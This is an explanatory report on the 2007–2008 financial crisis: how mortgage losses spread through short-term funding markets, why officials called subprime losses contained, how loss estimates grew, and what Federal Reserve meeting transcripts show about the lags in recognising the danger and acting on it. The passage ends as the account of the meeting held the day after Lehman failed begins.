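# Why authorities were slow to act on the early warnings of the 2008 financial crisis, and what that implies for early AI incidents

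## The course of the crisis from August 2007 to September 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 was the most severe since the Great Depression. It started with American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, and ended with American and European governments putting public money into their largest banks. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas announced that investors could no longer withdraw money from three of its funds, and banks across the world became reluctant to lend to one another. On 15 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and a general panic followed. In the thirteen months between those dates, central banks and finance ministries lent heavily and the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates, but no general rescue was in place when Lehman failed. The reasons officials did not do more now matter outside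 finance too, including to people who hope that early AI accidents will warn governments in time.

### How mortgage losses reached short-term lenders

Banks used to keep the mortgages they made until borrowers paid them off. By the early 2000s, many American lenders sold their mortgages within months to firms that pooled them and sold investors claims on the pool's monthly payments, a process called securitisation. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) describes how these firms cut each pool into slices, or tranches. Holders of the top slice were paid first, and holders of the bottom slice took the first losses. The top slice would lose money only if losses from defaults wiped out every slice below it, so rating agencies gave it AAA, their highest grade.

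Packagers then gathered lower-rated slices from many pools, bundled them into new securities called collateralised debt obligations, and sliced those in turn. About 80 percent of the new slices carried high ratings, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. The ratings relied on the assumption that house prices in Florida and Nevada would not fall together, and the United States had seen no nationwide fall since the Second World War. Prices eventually dropped by more than 30 percent across the country, and securities that had looked independent of one another went bad at the same time. The subprime loans that went into securities had grown from $18.5 billion in 1995 to $507.9 billion in 2005, according to *Financial Crisis?*, a briefing for Congress by Getter, Jickling and colleagues (2007).

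Banks were among the most active buyers of the securitised products they made, alongside pension funds and foreign institutions, although securitisation was supposed to spread the risk among investors able to bear it. Many banks kept their holdings in separate companies that did not appear on the banks' balance sheets. The international rules of the time required a bank to hold capital (the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first) of at least 8 percent of its loans. They required much less, and sometimes none, when the bank only stood ready to lend to a separate company that owned the loans. By 2007, 36 "structured investment vehicles" of this sort held about $400 billion in assets.

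These vehicles owned securities that would pay out over many years, and bought them with money borrowed for weeks or months. They borrowed mostly by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt with a pool of loans as collateral. The main buyers were money market funds, which savers treated as slightly better-paying bank accounts. When one batch of paper fell due, the vehicle sold another to pay it off. Investment banks ran a similar risk through repurchase agreements, or repo. In a repo, a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, which amounts to borrowing against collateral. Brunnermeier reports that the share of investment banks' assets financed by overnight repo roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007.

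Anyone who relies on renewing short-term loans is open to a run. A lender can decline to renew without believing that the borrower is in trouble, and doing so is much easier than finding out what is in the collateral. Deposit insurance gives ordinary savers a reason to leave their money in the bank, but money market funds holding commercial paper had no such protection. As subprime lenders began to fail in early 2007, repo lenders became less willing to take mortgage securities as collateral and shortened their loans, eventually to a single day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that investigated the crisis for the US government. Sound borrowers suffered too. Most structured investment vehicles had little subprime exposure, according to a passage from the commission's report quoted by Crane Data, a firm that follows money market funds, but the turmoil reached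 them anyway.

Asset-backed commercial paper fell by 37 percent in a year, from $1.18 trillion in August 2007 to $745 billion in August 2008, while other kinds of commercial paper held steady. Kacperczyk and Schnabl (2010), who give these figures, attribute the fall to investors' doubts about the collateral. Many banks had to take the vehicles that could no longer sell this paper back onto their own books, so the risk that securitisation had appeared to remove returned to them when cash was scarce.

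### Illiquid or insolvent

A firm that cannot pay its lenders today may have one of two problems, which call for different remedies. For example, suppose a vehicle owns mortgage securities and owes $90 in short-term paper. Lenders owed $30 decide not to renew, and the vehicle has no cash to repay them. The table shows its position at two values for the securities, each the price a patient seller could get.

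| | Securities worth $95 | Securities worth $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | $90 | $90 |
| Capital (assets minus debts) | $5 | −$5 |
| Debts after a $30 emergency loan pays off the departing lenders | $90 | $90 |
| Capital after the loan | $5 | −$5 |
| Kind of problem | Liquidity | Solvency |

If the vehicle's assets are worth $95, they cover its $90 of debt, but it has a liquidity problem because it cannot turn them into cash in time. An emergency loan lets it pay the lenders who want to leave, and it repays the loan as the mortgage payments come in. If the assets are worth $85, the vehicle has a solvency problem because its assets are worth less than its debts. The same loan then pays the first lenders in full and leaves everyone else, including the emergency lender, with $90 of claims on $85 of assets. Either someone puts in at least $5 of new capital, or creditors lose $5.

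A liquidity problem left alone can become a solvency problem. Suppose the vehicle with $95 of securities gets no loan and has to sell in a hurry, at a price that values the whole holding at only $80. It must sell three eighths of its securities to raise $30. The rest would fetch about $59.40 in an unhurried sale, but the vehicle still owes $60, so it is now insolvent.

Hurried sales also push down the price for everyone else who holds the same securities. Brunnermeier gives the example of an investor who buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of capital and $90 million of debt. A 5 percent fall in the assets' value wipes out half the capital. If the investor must keep the original 10-to-1 ratio of assets to capital, they have to sell $45 million of assets into a falling market, leaving $50 million. The large American investment banks could absorb much smaller losses. The FDIC cites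 ratios as high as 40 to 1 in 2007, at which a 2.5 percent fall in asset values wipes out all the capital.

A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere in a panic. The loan keeps the firm from being forced to sell its assets, and the central bank runs little risk if the firm is solvent. The standing objection is moral hazard, which means that those who expect to be rescued tend to take more risk. This objection applies to any emergency help, but most strongly to help for an insolvent firm, whose creditors would otherwise have lost money through their own misjudgement.

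All of this assumes that somebody knows whether the securities are worth $95 or $85. In August 2007 nobody did, because trading had stopped. BNP Paribas (2007) said it had frozen its funds because it was "impossible to value certain assets fairly regardless of their quality or credit rating". A central banker could not tell from this notice whether the problem was a shortage of cash or insolvency.

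### From the freeze to the collapse

Investors had noticed the rise in subprime defaults by February 2007. New Century, a large subprime lender, went bankrupt in April, and two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns ran into trouble in June. At the end of July IKB, a small German bank, could not supply the cash it had promised its off-balance-sheet vehicle, and German public and private banks organized a €3.5 billion rescue. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, nevertheless left its main rate at 5.25 percent on 7 August.

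BNP Paribas announced its freeze two days later. The average interest rate on asset-backed commercial paper rose from 5.39 to 6.14 percent between 8 and 10 August. On 9 August the European Central Bank offered eurozone banks as much overnight money as they asked for, and 49 of them took €94.8 billion, as Business Standard's *ECB offers 94.84bn euros to boost liquidity* reported. The Federal Reserve bought $24 billion of government securities that day and $38 billion the next to add cash to the banking system and hold the overnight rate down.

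On 17 August the Federal Reserve (2007) cut the discount rate, the interest rate it charges banks on direct loans, by half a percentage point to 5.75 percent, and offered loans of up to 30 days. The same day, its *FOMC statement* (2007) said that the risks to economic growth "have increased appreciably". The European Central Bank followed on 22 August with €40 billion of three-month loans, which its *Supplementary longer-term refinancing operation* (2007) called "a technical measure".

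BNP Paribas reopened two of the frozen funds in late August, with their values down 0.97 and 1.78 percent, and the third two days later, down 1.21 percent. None of the securities in the funds had defaulted. People inclined to see the August turmoil as a brief panic could now cite the funds that had set it off as evidence.

The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* dates the Bank of England's emergency loan to Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, to 13 September 2007. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalized the bank in February 2008. The Federal Reserve lowered its main rate to 4.75 percent on 18 September. In October the big banks began to report large losses on mortgage securities, and for a few weeks they seemed to have reported all of them. But in November it became clear that an estimate of about $200 billion for total mortgage losses was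 too low, and banks had to write off more. Between November and mid-January, foreign state investment funds put more than $38 billion of new capital into major US banks.

By December the Federal Reserve could see that its rate cuts were not reaching the banks that were short of cash. Banks disliked borrowing at the discount rate because it might make them look weak. On 12 December the Fed therefore announced the Term Auction Facility (TAF), through which banks could bid anonymously for 28-day loans against a wide range of collateral, including mortgage securities. In January 2008 it cut its main rate twice in nine days, to 3.5 and then 3 percent, after share prices fell around the world.

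Bear Stearns lost its overnight funding in the second week of March. That weekend, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped arrange its sale to JPMorgan Chase, with a $30 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve also made direct loans available to investment banks for the first time. This eased the pressure on the other investment banks, including Lehman, but mortgage defaults kept rising.

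The crisis next reached Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies with government charters that packaged a large fraction of US mortgages. Investors had long assumed that the government would stand behind their debts. On 13 July the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, announced plans to make that backing explicit. Their shares kept falling, and on 7 September the government took control of both companies.

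Federal officials spent the weekend of 12 to 14 September looking for a buyer for Lehman. Barclays and Bank of America would not buy it without a government guarantee, officials declined to give one, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday the 15th. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG in return for a stake of about 80 percent. AIG had sold protection against default on more than $440 billion of bonds, and its customers were demanding collateral that it did not have.

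Also on the 16th, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with $65 billion under management, disclosed losses on $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper, little more than 1 percent of its holdings. But money market funds promise to return a dollar for every dollar invested, and this one's shares were now worth 97 cents. Investors pulled about $172 billion out of such funds. According to Kacperczyk and Schnabl, the run stopped only on 19 September, when the government announced that it would insure the funds. News of a $700 billion plan to support the banks came out the same day. The plan passed Congress in early October after a political fight, and the government then pushed capital into the major banks as a group.

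### Slow to see, or slow to act

There could have been two kinds of delay between August 2007 and September 2008. The recognition lag is the time between a warning sign appearing and officials judging that it signals a serious danger. The action lag is the time between that judgement and a measure large enough to meet the danger. If most of the delay was recognition lag, better data or more sceptical analysis might have shortened it. Better data would have done little if officials already understood the danger but lacked the powers, money or will to respond.

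The lags are hard to tell apart. In its statement of 17 August 2007, eight days after the freeze, the FOMC named slower economic growth as the danger. A central bank can see that risk early and still miss, for another year, that some of the country's largest financial firms may be insolvent.

The action lag ends with decisive action, which here means public capital, guarantees or takeovers on a scale meant to end the crisis. Rate cuts and short-term loans do not count. By the end of April 2008, the Federal Reserve had cut its main rate from 5.25 to 2 percent, created the TAF, and begun lending to investment banks. This report needs to explain why it and the Treasury chose those measures and stopped there. A 28-day loan only delays the failure of a firm with $85 of securities and $90 of debts by 28 days. Cheaper credit helps more if it raises the price of the securities, but the rise has to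 be large.

Before Lehman failed, governments used the stronger tools on one firm at a time. Britain nationalised Northern Rock, and the US government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They adopted no system-wide measure until late September 2008. Brunnermeier, writing soon afterwards, called the earlier approach reactive and piecemeal.

People have offered five explanations for this. More than one may be right, since the officials worked under different laws and changed their minds at different times.

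- Officials misread the danger. Many said in public that subprime losses would not spread, and Golub, Kaya and Reay, whose study the economics blog Conversable Economist summarises, argue that the Federal Reserve believed it could clean up after a burst bubble.
- They recognised the stress but treated insolvency as illiquidity, and so offered loans to firms that needed capital.
- They held back on principle, to avoid moral hazard. By Brunnermeier's account, one reason for refusing Lehman a guarantee was that the firm and its trading partners had had ample time to prepare.
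- They lacked the legal power or the votes. The Federal Reserve could lend to firms other than banks only under an emergency clause, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, and a general injection of public capital needed Congress.
- Waiting was reasonable on what was then known. In September 2007 Getter and colleagues could still write that the rise in subprime delinquencies was a small portion of the mortgage market, and a former central banker told the Gulf Times that there had been a worry about overreacting to events in financial markets.

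## What officials said and forecast about subprime losses

The case that officials misread the danger rests largely on their public statements in 2007. They repeatedly said that subprime losses were contained, meaning that the losses would not spread to the wider financial system or economy. Most of these claims came with reservations that later accounts left out. The claims also relied on simple arithmetic that seemed sound to many people outside government.

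### From "contained" to "significant risk"

The most famous claim came on 28 March 2007, when Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that "at this juncture" the impact of subprime problems on the economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained" (Bernanke 2007, *The economic outlook*). He had just said that the implications for the housing market as a whole were "less clear". His reason was that prime borrowers, and subprime borrowers with fixed interest rates, were still paying on time. The trouble was in subprime loans with variable rates, which made up a little under 10 percent of all mortgages. Later in the testimony he said that the housing correction could be worse than expected, "perhaps exacerbated by problems in the subprime sector", and could spread to jobs and consumer spending. He did not list a bank failure or a halt in lending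 between banks among the risks to his forecast.

Three weeks later Paulson said that "all the signs I look at" showed housing "at or near the bottom". MarketWatch reported the remarks, and the blog Calculated Risk reprinted them in *Housing Bottom Callers* (2007). The blogger wrote that some prominent economist, analyst or official had called the bottom every month for most of the past year.

Bernanke (2007) went further in Chicago on 17 May. In *The Subprime Mortgage Market*, he said the effect on the broader housing market would "likely be limited" and that "we do not expect significant spillovers", this time to the financial system as well as the economy. He did expect delinquencies and foreclosures to keep rising that year and the next. About 11 percent of adjustable-rate subprime loans were already in foreclosure or at least ninety days overdue, twice the rate of mid-2005. But he noted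 in a footnote that the rate had also reached about 11 percent in late 2001 and early 2002, and no banking crisis had followed. Most of the lenders in trouble were not insured banks. Bernanke also offered the reassurance that investment banks and hedge funds were buying more subprime securities as other buyers withdrew. These firms ran largely on borrowed money, so the loans were moving towards some of the owners least able to absorb a loss.

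A trade magazine's headline for the speech, Builder's *Bernanke: Subprime Fallout Won't Spread*, left out both "likely" and "significant".

On 19 July, Bernanke told the Senate Banking Committee that "some estimates" put subprime losses between $50 billion and $100 billion, according to the hearing transcript, *Federal Reserve's Second Monetary Policy Report for 2007* (2008). He did not say whose estimates they were. He was answering Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, who had said he doubted that the problem was "largely isolated and contained", as the committee had been told. Bernanke called the losses "fairly significant" and said homeowners' distress would probably get worse before it got better, but the Federal Reserve's main worry was still inflation.

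Paulson was more optimistic. On 27 July he described the turbulence in markets as a "wake-up call" in a healthy economy, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Economy by Senior Administration Officials* (2007). Five days later, in Beijing, he told a reporter that falling markets had not changed his view that housing was near the bottom and subprime was contained. In the U.S. Treasury's *Transcript of Secretary Paulson's Press Roundtable Beijing, China, August 1, 2007* (2007), he explains that he had called the damage "largely contained because we have a diverse and healthy economy". He also said that the problem would take a good while to resolve and that "losses may occur in a number of institutions", eight days before BNP Paribas froze its funds.

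About a week after the freeze, Paulson was still offering reassurance. He told the Wall Street Journal that the turmoil would "extract a penalty on the growth rate" but that the economy and markets were "strong enough to absorb the losses" without a recession (Calculated Risk 2007, *Paulson*). By the end of August, however, Bernanke was saying that the effects had reached the broader mortgage market and financial markets generally (Bernanke 2007, *Housing, Housing Finance, and Monetary Policy*). In mid-October both men said in speeches that housing posed a significant risk to the economy (Henn 2007, *Changing their subprime tune*).

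Officials therefore maintained publicly for about seven months that the subprime trouble was contained, and they had dropped that claim eleven months before Lehman failed. A belief that the trouble would stay inside the subprime market does not explain why they didn't act decisively in 2008.

At a Joint Economic Committee hearing on 8 November, Senator Charles Schumer told Bernanke that the subprime mess "has not been contained" and had become "a contagion" (*The Economic Outlook*, 2008). He praised the Federal Reserve's response in August but complained that no regulator was acting "quickly or boldly enough". Bernanke said in his opening statement that credit concerns had "quickly spilled over into a number of other areas" of finance. He saw "scant evidence of spillovers" from housing to the rest of the economy, which had grown at a rate of 3.9 percent in the third quarter. When Schumer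 asked him to rate the chance of a recession from 1 to 10, he declined. "Economists are extremely bad at predicting turning points," he said, "and we don't pretend to be any better."

### Why the losses looked small

Bernanke's top figure of $100 billion was small beside almost anything an economist would compare it with. *On "Leveraged Losses"* (Mishkin, 2008), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, compared the losses with the stock market. By then the estimate had risen to $400 billion, which was still less than 2 percent of the value of American shares. Share prices sometimes fall by that much in a day with little effect on the economy.

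The table makes the same comparison for both figures, using mortgage and capital totals from *Leveraged Losses* (Greenlaw, Hatzius and colleagues, 2008), a study by two bank economists and two academics. The last row uses the study's assumption that half of any loss falls on US firms that invest mainly with borrowed money.

| Compared with | Size | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
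| US shares | $22 trillion | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| US home mortgage debt | $11 trillion | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Capital of US banks, hedge funds and other leveraged firms | $1.7 trillion | 3% | 12% |

A loss of 3 percent of capital would be a bad quarter for the industry. Falling house prices did not seem likely to cut household spending by much either. In November Bernanke told Schumer that each dollar of lost housing wealth reduces a homeowner's spending by 4 to 9 cents, so a trillion-dollar loss would cut spending by only $40 billion to $90 billion, perhaps over several years.

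People also believed that securitisation had spread the losses thinly. Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the Federal Reserve who wanted much tougher rules on subprime lenders, agreed with its chairman on this. He said at the July hearing that the "very dispersion of risk" made subprime less of a worry for the economy, even as it made it harder for homeowners to renegotiate their loans.

### What the comparison left out

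The comparison with share prices fails because leveraged firms held a much larger share of mortgage debt than of stocks. Greenlaw and colleagues found that these firms held less than 1.3 percent of US stocks. Most of the rest belonged to households, pension funds and others who had not borrowed to buy them, and who therefore did not have to act when prices fell. But leveraged US firms held about half of all home mortgage debt. They also held 49 percent of the subprime exposure that analysts could trace to an owner, including $233 billion at American hedge funds and $75 billion at investment banks. Brokers and hedge funds together had about $171 billion of capital and $5.4 trillion of assets, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in asset values would have wiped out their capital.

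A leveraged firm that loses capital has to raise more or shrink. Greenlaw and colleagues calculated how a $200 billion loss, half of their $400 billion estimate, would affect the whole sector. They assumed that firms would replace half of the loss with new capital and become slightly more cautious, holding $9.50 of assets for each dollar of capital instead of $10.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Assets at the start | $20.5 trillion |
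| Capital at the start (one tenth of assets) | $2.05 trillion |
| Capital after losing $200 billion and raising $100 billion | $1.95 trillion |
| Assets that this capital supports at 9.5 to 1 | $18.525 trillion |
| Assets the firms must shed | $1.975 trillion |
| Part of this that is credit to households and businesses (46%) | about $910 billion |

The 46 percent in the last row is the share of the leveraged sector's assets that it can lend to outsiders. It excludes the large loans that banks make to one another and to firms such as Fannie Mae, because these cancel out across the sector. Lending to outsiders is therefore limited to the money outsiders deposit, about 36 percent of the sector's assets, plus the sector's own capital, another 10 percent. On these figures, each dollar that the leveraged firms lost would reduce lending to everyone else by about $4.55. Greenlaw and colleagues estimated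 that the drop in lending would lower economic growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points over a year.

About half of the $910 billion comes from the assumed drop in leverage from 10 to 9.5, which the four economists admit is arbitrary. If the firms had stayed at 10 to 1, the cut in credit would have been $460 billion. The assumption was not extreme, though, because firms usually reduce leverage when their measure of how much they might lose on a bad day rises, and the large investment banks' measure had doubled between May 2006 and November 2007.

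The same method can be applied to the subprime losses of $50 billion to $100 billion that Bernanke cited in July 2007. Greenlaw and colleagues estimate that subprime losses of that size implied less than $150 billion of losses on all mortgages. If leveraged firms had borne half of $150 billion, raised new capital to replace half of what they lost, and reduced their leverage by 5 percent, they would have cut credit to households and businesses by about $635 billion. With no change in leverage, the cut would have been about $170 billion. So an official could have seen in July that the damage might be several times the loss, even using a loss estimate that turned out to be far too low. The missing information was who owned the mortgages and how much those owners had borrowed.

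Mishkin discussed the study publicly on 29 February 2008, the day it appeared. He found its basic story "reasonably plausible" but thought the true damage could be smaller or larger than the estimate. Other lenders might step in where banks withdrew, since "Banks are special, but not that special", although the market for new mortgage securities had nearly closed, which made this harder. A modest loss at a key firm, such as a bond insurer, could have large effects that an average would not capture. He also doubted the estimate of the effect on growth. Banks lend less when they expect a weak economy, so it is hard to tell whether reduced lending slows growth or the reverse.

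The calculation also leaves out runs. It assumes that firms lose money, raise some capital, and shrink in an orderly way. About two weeks after Mishkin spoke, Bear Stearns lost its overnight funding over a few days. Still, by the end of February 2008, more than six months before Lehman's bankruptcy, a Federal Reserve governor had publicly accepted the main reason why containment had failed.

### How the loss estimates grew

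| Date | Who gave the estimate | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Bernanke, citing "some estimates" | $50 billion to $100 billion, subprime only |
| November 2007 | Goldman Sachs | $243 billion, or $495 billion in a bad case |
| December 2007 | Lehman Brothers | $250 billion, or $320 billion in a bad case |
| January 2008 | Bernanke | "several multiples" of $100 billion |
| February 2008 | Greenlaw and colleagues | about $400 billion |

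Greenlaw and colleagues collected the earlier estimates in this table. The Goldman Sachs, Lehman and February 2008 figures cover all mortgages. In September 2008 Greenlaw's co-author Hatzius (2008) restated the group's result using an assumed loss of $500 billion. On a like-for-like basis, the loss figure more than tripled in fourteen months.

Part of the reason is that analysts made these forecasts by grouping mortgages by the year they were made and assuming that each year's loans would default in the same pattern as earlier ones. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of 2004 loans, whose default rate rose from 1 percent after one year to 4 percent after three. If 3 percent of 2006 loans had defaulted by the end of 2007, the same fourfold rise would bring the rate to 12 percent by 2009. The detailed records needed for this method went back only to the mid-1990s, and national house prices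 had not fallen in that time, so the models had no data on what borrowers do when they owe more than their house is worth.

By late 2006, 7 percent of Americans with mortgages were in that position. A 15 percent fall in prices would raise the share to 21 percent, or about 10.5 million households. Bernanke was right when he said in May that past price gains had left most homeowners with plenty of equity, but a minority of that size was enough to cause the damage that followed.

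To get around the missing data, the four economists looked at California, Massachusetts and Texas, which had each had a housing bust in the 1980s or 1990s. Prices there fell by 10 to 15 percent, and the rate at which lenders started foreclosures roughly tripled. If the same happened nationally, lenders would start foreclosure on an extra 13.5 percent of mortgages over several years, or about $1.5 trillion of the $11 trillion outstanding. If 55 to 60 percent of those cases ended in repossession, and lenders lost half of each repossessed loan, their losses would total a little over $400 billion. Two other methods gave similar answers. Mishkin was impressed by how closely the results agreed but pointed out that the state figures came from a time with little subprime lending.

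This estimate was also too optimistic about house prices, which eventually fell by more than 30 percent, the decline in Lehman's bad case. The central forecasts were repeatedly too optimistic because each one assumed a fairly mild fall in prices. The bad cases were more useful for planning. Goldman's bad case in November 2007 gave roughly the figure that Hatzius used ten months later.

### Reassurance as a policy

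Officials may have had a good reason to sound calmer than they felt. If Bernanke had believed in the autumn of 2007 that several large firms might be insolvent, saying so might have started a run that brought down firms that could otherwise have survived. Schumer seems to have accepted this. At the November hearing, he told Bernanke that if his position kept him from speaking publicly about the changes needed, he should "speak privately to members of the Administration" and push them to act.

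This defence works better for the months after August than for the spring, when there was no panic to worsen. It also justifies silence better than it justifies a forecast. In November Bernanke refused to give odds on a recession, and in May he could have refused to predict how far subprime losses would spread. Reassurance can also do harm. A general injection of public capital needed a vote in Congress, and members who had heard for months that the problem was contained had less reason to prepare for one. Officials whose reassurances turn out to be wrong will also find it harder to calm people the next time.

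If officials have reason to sound calm to avoid a run, their public statements reveal little about what they believe. Suppose an official who expects the losses to be contained would say so nine times out of ten, and one who privately fears a crisis would say the same thing eight times out of ten. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely should respond to the statement by raising the chance that the official is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent.

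Officials' actions are better evidence of what they believed than their public statements, because a false signal sent through policy would have had consequences for them. When the FOMC left its interest rate unchanged two days before the freeze, it named inflation as its main concern. If its members had secretly expected a financial crisis, they would have had little reason to delay a cut, so they probably did believe at that point that the damage would be limited. The later rate cuts are harder to interpret, because the Federal Reserve would have made them whether it feared an ordinary recession or the insolvency of large banks. For the months after August, the records of its private meetings are therefore much more useful evidence than its speeches.

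## What the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts show

The Federal Reserve records the FOMC's meetings and publishes edited transcripts about five years later. The governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks all take part, though not all vote. Participants knew that outsiders would not read their words for years, so they had less reason to sound calm than in public. But more than sixty people attended at least part of the September 2007 meeting, and an official who suspected that a particular bank was insolvent might not have said so in front of them.

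### August 2007

When the Committee met on 7 August, two days before BNP Paribas froze its funds, its staff presented both worrying and reassuring evidence. According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 7, 2007 Presentation Materials* (2007), borrowers with new subprime loans were falling behind faster than earlier borrowers had, and it cost more to insure the debt of large banks and brokers against default. But corporate defaults were near a historic low, and analysts were raising their forecasts of company profits. The staff drafted options to cut the main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, leave it at 5.25 percent, or raise it by a quarter point. In one simulation with an inflation goal of 1.5 percent, the best policy was to raise the rate to about 6 percent in 2008.

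Most of the 17 participants forecast that the economy would grow by 2.2 to 2.7 percent in 2008, slightly less than they had forecast in June. Seven thought growth was more likely to fall short of their forecasts than to exceed them, and ten thought the risks were balanced. *Days Before Housing Bust, Fed Doubted Need to Act* (Appelbaum, 2013) quotes the transcript, in which William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed, bet that the financial upset "is not going to change fundamentally what's going on in the real economy". Bernanke wondered why about $100 billion of subprime losses had wiped trillions of dollars off the value of financial assets. Greenlaw and colleagues gave part of the answer six months later in their study of leveraged firms.

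Abolafia (2020), in *Stewards of the Market*, quotes an unnamed speaker at the meeting who already felt "appreciable angst" about the subprime fallout, "which I now perceive to be spreading beyond that sector". The Committee nevertheless left the rate unchanged and named inflation as its main concern. It said in its announcement that "the housing correction is ongoing", although Appelbaum writes that the announcement did not mention housing.

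Three days later, the day after the freeze, the participants spoke by telephone. Bill Dudley, who managed the Federal Reserve's trading in financial markets, told them that the American commercial paper market was still working, but buyers were dropping some borrowers and often lending only overnight. The Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007* (2007) also records that Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, had no sign of funding pressure at the major diversified banks. Some reported that money was flowing in, though he warned that this could change quickly. Dennis Lockhart of the Atlanta Fed asked whether any European or Japanese institution was in serious trouble. Geithner replied that foreign supervisors had not told him of a solvency problem at any major European institution, "but that doesn't mean there isn't one". So officials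 considered insolvency within a day of the freeze, but set it aside because they had no evidence of it.

Bernanke thought that trading in subprime securities had stopped, nobody knew what they were worth, and the rest of the market had frozen as a result. He said buyers and sellers could find new prices if the Federal Reserve supplied cash, and called this "a question of market functioning, not a question of bailing anybody out". Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed joked that markets were working fine and "the quantities just happen to be zero right now in some of them". Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed supported the offer of cash but wanted something in return from creditors who had behaved recklessly. Geithner disagreed because he thought conditions would make the offer less reassuring.

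The Committee did not change interest rates that morning. Bernanke said that if things got worse, the next steps might be dollar loans to Europe, a lower discount rate, and a lower main rate. The Federal Reserve had taken all three steps by December, but none of them would have given a bank more capital.

In another call the following week, Bernanke spoke of "a certain amount of panic" and a possible downward spiral. According to Appelbaum, he still wanted to delay cutting the main rate until economic data clearly justified it, partly because, as he put it, "I'd really prefer to avoid giving any impression of a bailout". Concern about moral hazard therefore helped delay the first rate cut by about a month, even though Bernanke could see that the danger had grown.

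### September and December 2007

By 18 September Dudley could explain how the trouble had spread, as the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007* (2007) shows. He put subprime losses at $100 billion to $200 billion, double the estimate Bernanke had given the Senate in July. Losses on highly rated subprime securities had made investors distrust other complicated securities, including the commercial paper of the off-balance-sheet vehicles. Banks had promised cash to many of those vehicles, and had promised loans for company buyouts that they could no longer sell to investors. They did not know how much of this they would end up holding, so they held on to their cash, lending it only overnight.

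This is most of the mechanism that economists describe today. Dudley was less worried about the outcome. Fisher had gathered from a staff briefing that the largest banks could absorb more than they expected to have to, with a figure of $1 trillion for five banks. Dudley agreed that American banks were well capitalised and should cope, "with one or two exceptions". He also described a worse case, in which banks could not sell the buyout loans and had to write them down, so that their capital shrank just as their balance sheets grew. But he thought the uncertainty would probably be "more of a problem than the actual reality". If he had been right, the proper remedy would have been to lend banks cash until the uncertainty passed.

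David Stockton, the Federal Reserve's chief forecaster, then had to turn Dudley's account into an economic forecast. He said the links between finance and spending in the staff's main models were "still rudimentary", and that much of what had happened did not enter the models at all. The models had tended to predict too much spending in earlier periods of financial stress, so the staff lowered their forecast by roughly the average size of that error, which was about half a percentage point of growth in the second half of 2007 and another half point in 2008. They expected house prices to fall by 5 percent over two years.

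Stockton was also worried about a false alarm. He read out a gloomy staff forecast from September 1998, when financial markets were in turmoil, and then one from March 1999, when the same staff had to raise their figures because the economy was booming. He added that the staff had made the opposite mistake in 1990 and 2000, when they predicted a slowdown and got a recession. Averaging such episodes gives a forecast of moderate damage. If no loss and a 3 percent loss of output are equally likely, the average is a 1.5 percent loss, which will not happen in either case. Stockton seemed to know this, because he told the Committee that the "very soft landing" in his forecast "would be nearly unprecedented", and that its assumption that the worst of the turmoil was already happening was more likely to be too hopeful than too gloomy.

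The Committee cut its main rate by half a point that day, twice the usual step. Geithner warned members that they might have to resolve their ambivalence quickly, according to Appelbaum.

The optimists had lost ground by 11 December. Delinquencies and foreclosures on subprime loans were near or above their highest levels since 1998, according to the staff's charts in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee December 11, 2007 Presentation Materials* (2007). Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed said she had hoped in the autumn that the turmoil would fade, but a credit crunch and a recession now seemed "all too real". Geithner saw a growing chance of "a deep and protracted recession", with financial trouble as one of its main causes. He wanted the Committee to set policy to make that less likely, even though a milder outcome was still possible. Another participant,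 whom Abolafia does not name, said, "I'm confused, and I don't understand the situation." Stockton's staff still forecast no recession, although one had begun that month.

In December 2007, the Federal Reserve lowered its main rate by a quarter of a point to 4.25 percent. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed cast the only dissenting vote, for a cut of half a point. Bernanke argued for the smaller cut on the grounds that financial strain was holding back the economy, so a rate that would normally be neutral had perhaps become "somewhat restrictive" (TheMoneyIllusion, *December 2007, part 3; It’s lonely at the top*). In the staff's main model, the neutral rate had fallen by 0.7 percentage points since the previous meeting. This was a sensible way to choose an interest rate, but it reduced a banking crisis to a small change in one number, and the Committee could not use it to judge whether the banks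 had enough capital.

Officials therefore saw within days that subprime losses had disrupted lending, and within about four months several of them feared a serious recession. In these discussions, they came closest to recognising a separate danger, that large firms might be insolvent, when they asked about it and were told that no evidence had turned up. Critics who say the Federal Reserve did not see the crisis coming and defenders who say it responded within days are often talking about different dangers.

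### The day after Lehman failed

By summer 2008 the panic over Bear Stearns had passed and oil and food prices were rising, so inflation again took up much of the Committee's time. The Committee's next meeting was on 16 September, the morning after Lehman's bankruptcy. Geithner missed it to deal with AIG. Bernanke started the meeting late and asked everyone to give their views on the economy and interest rates in a single round.

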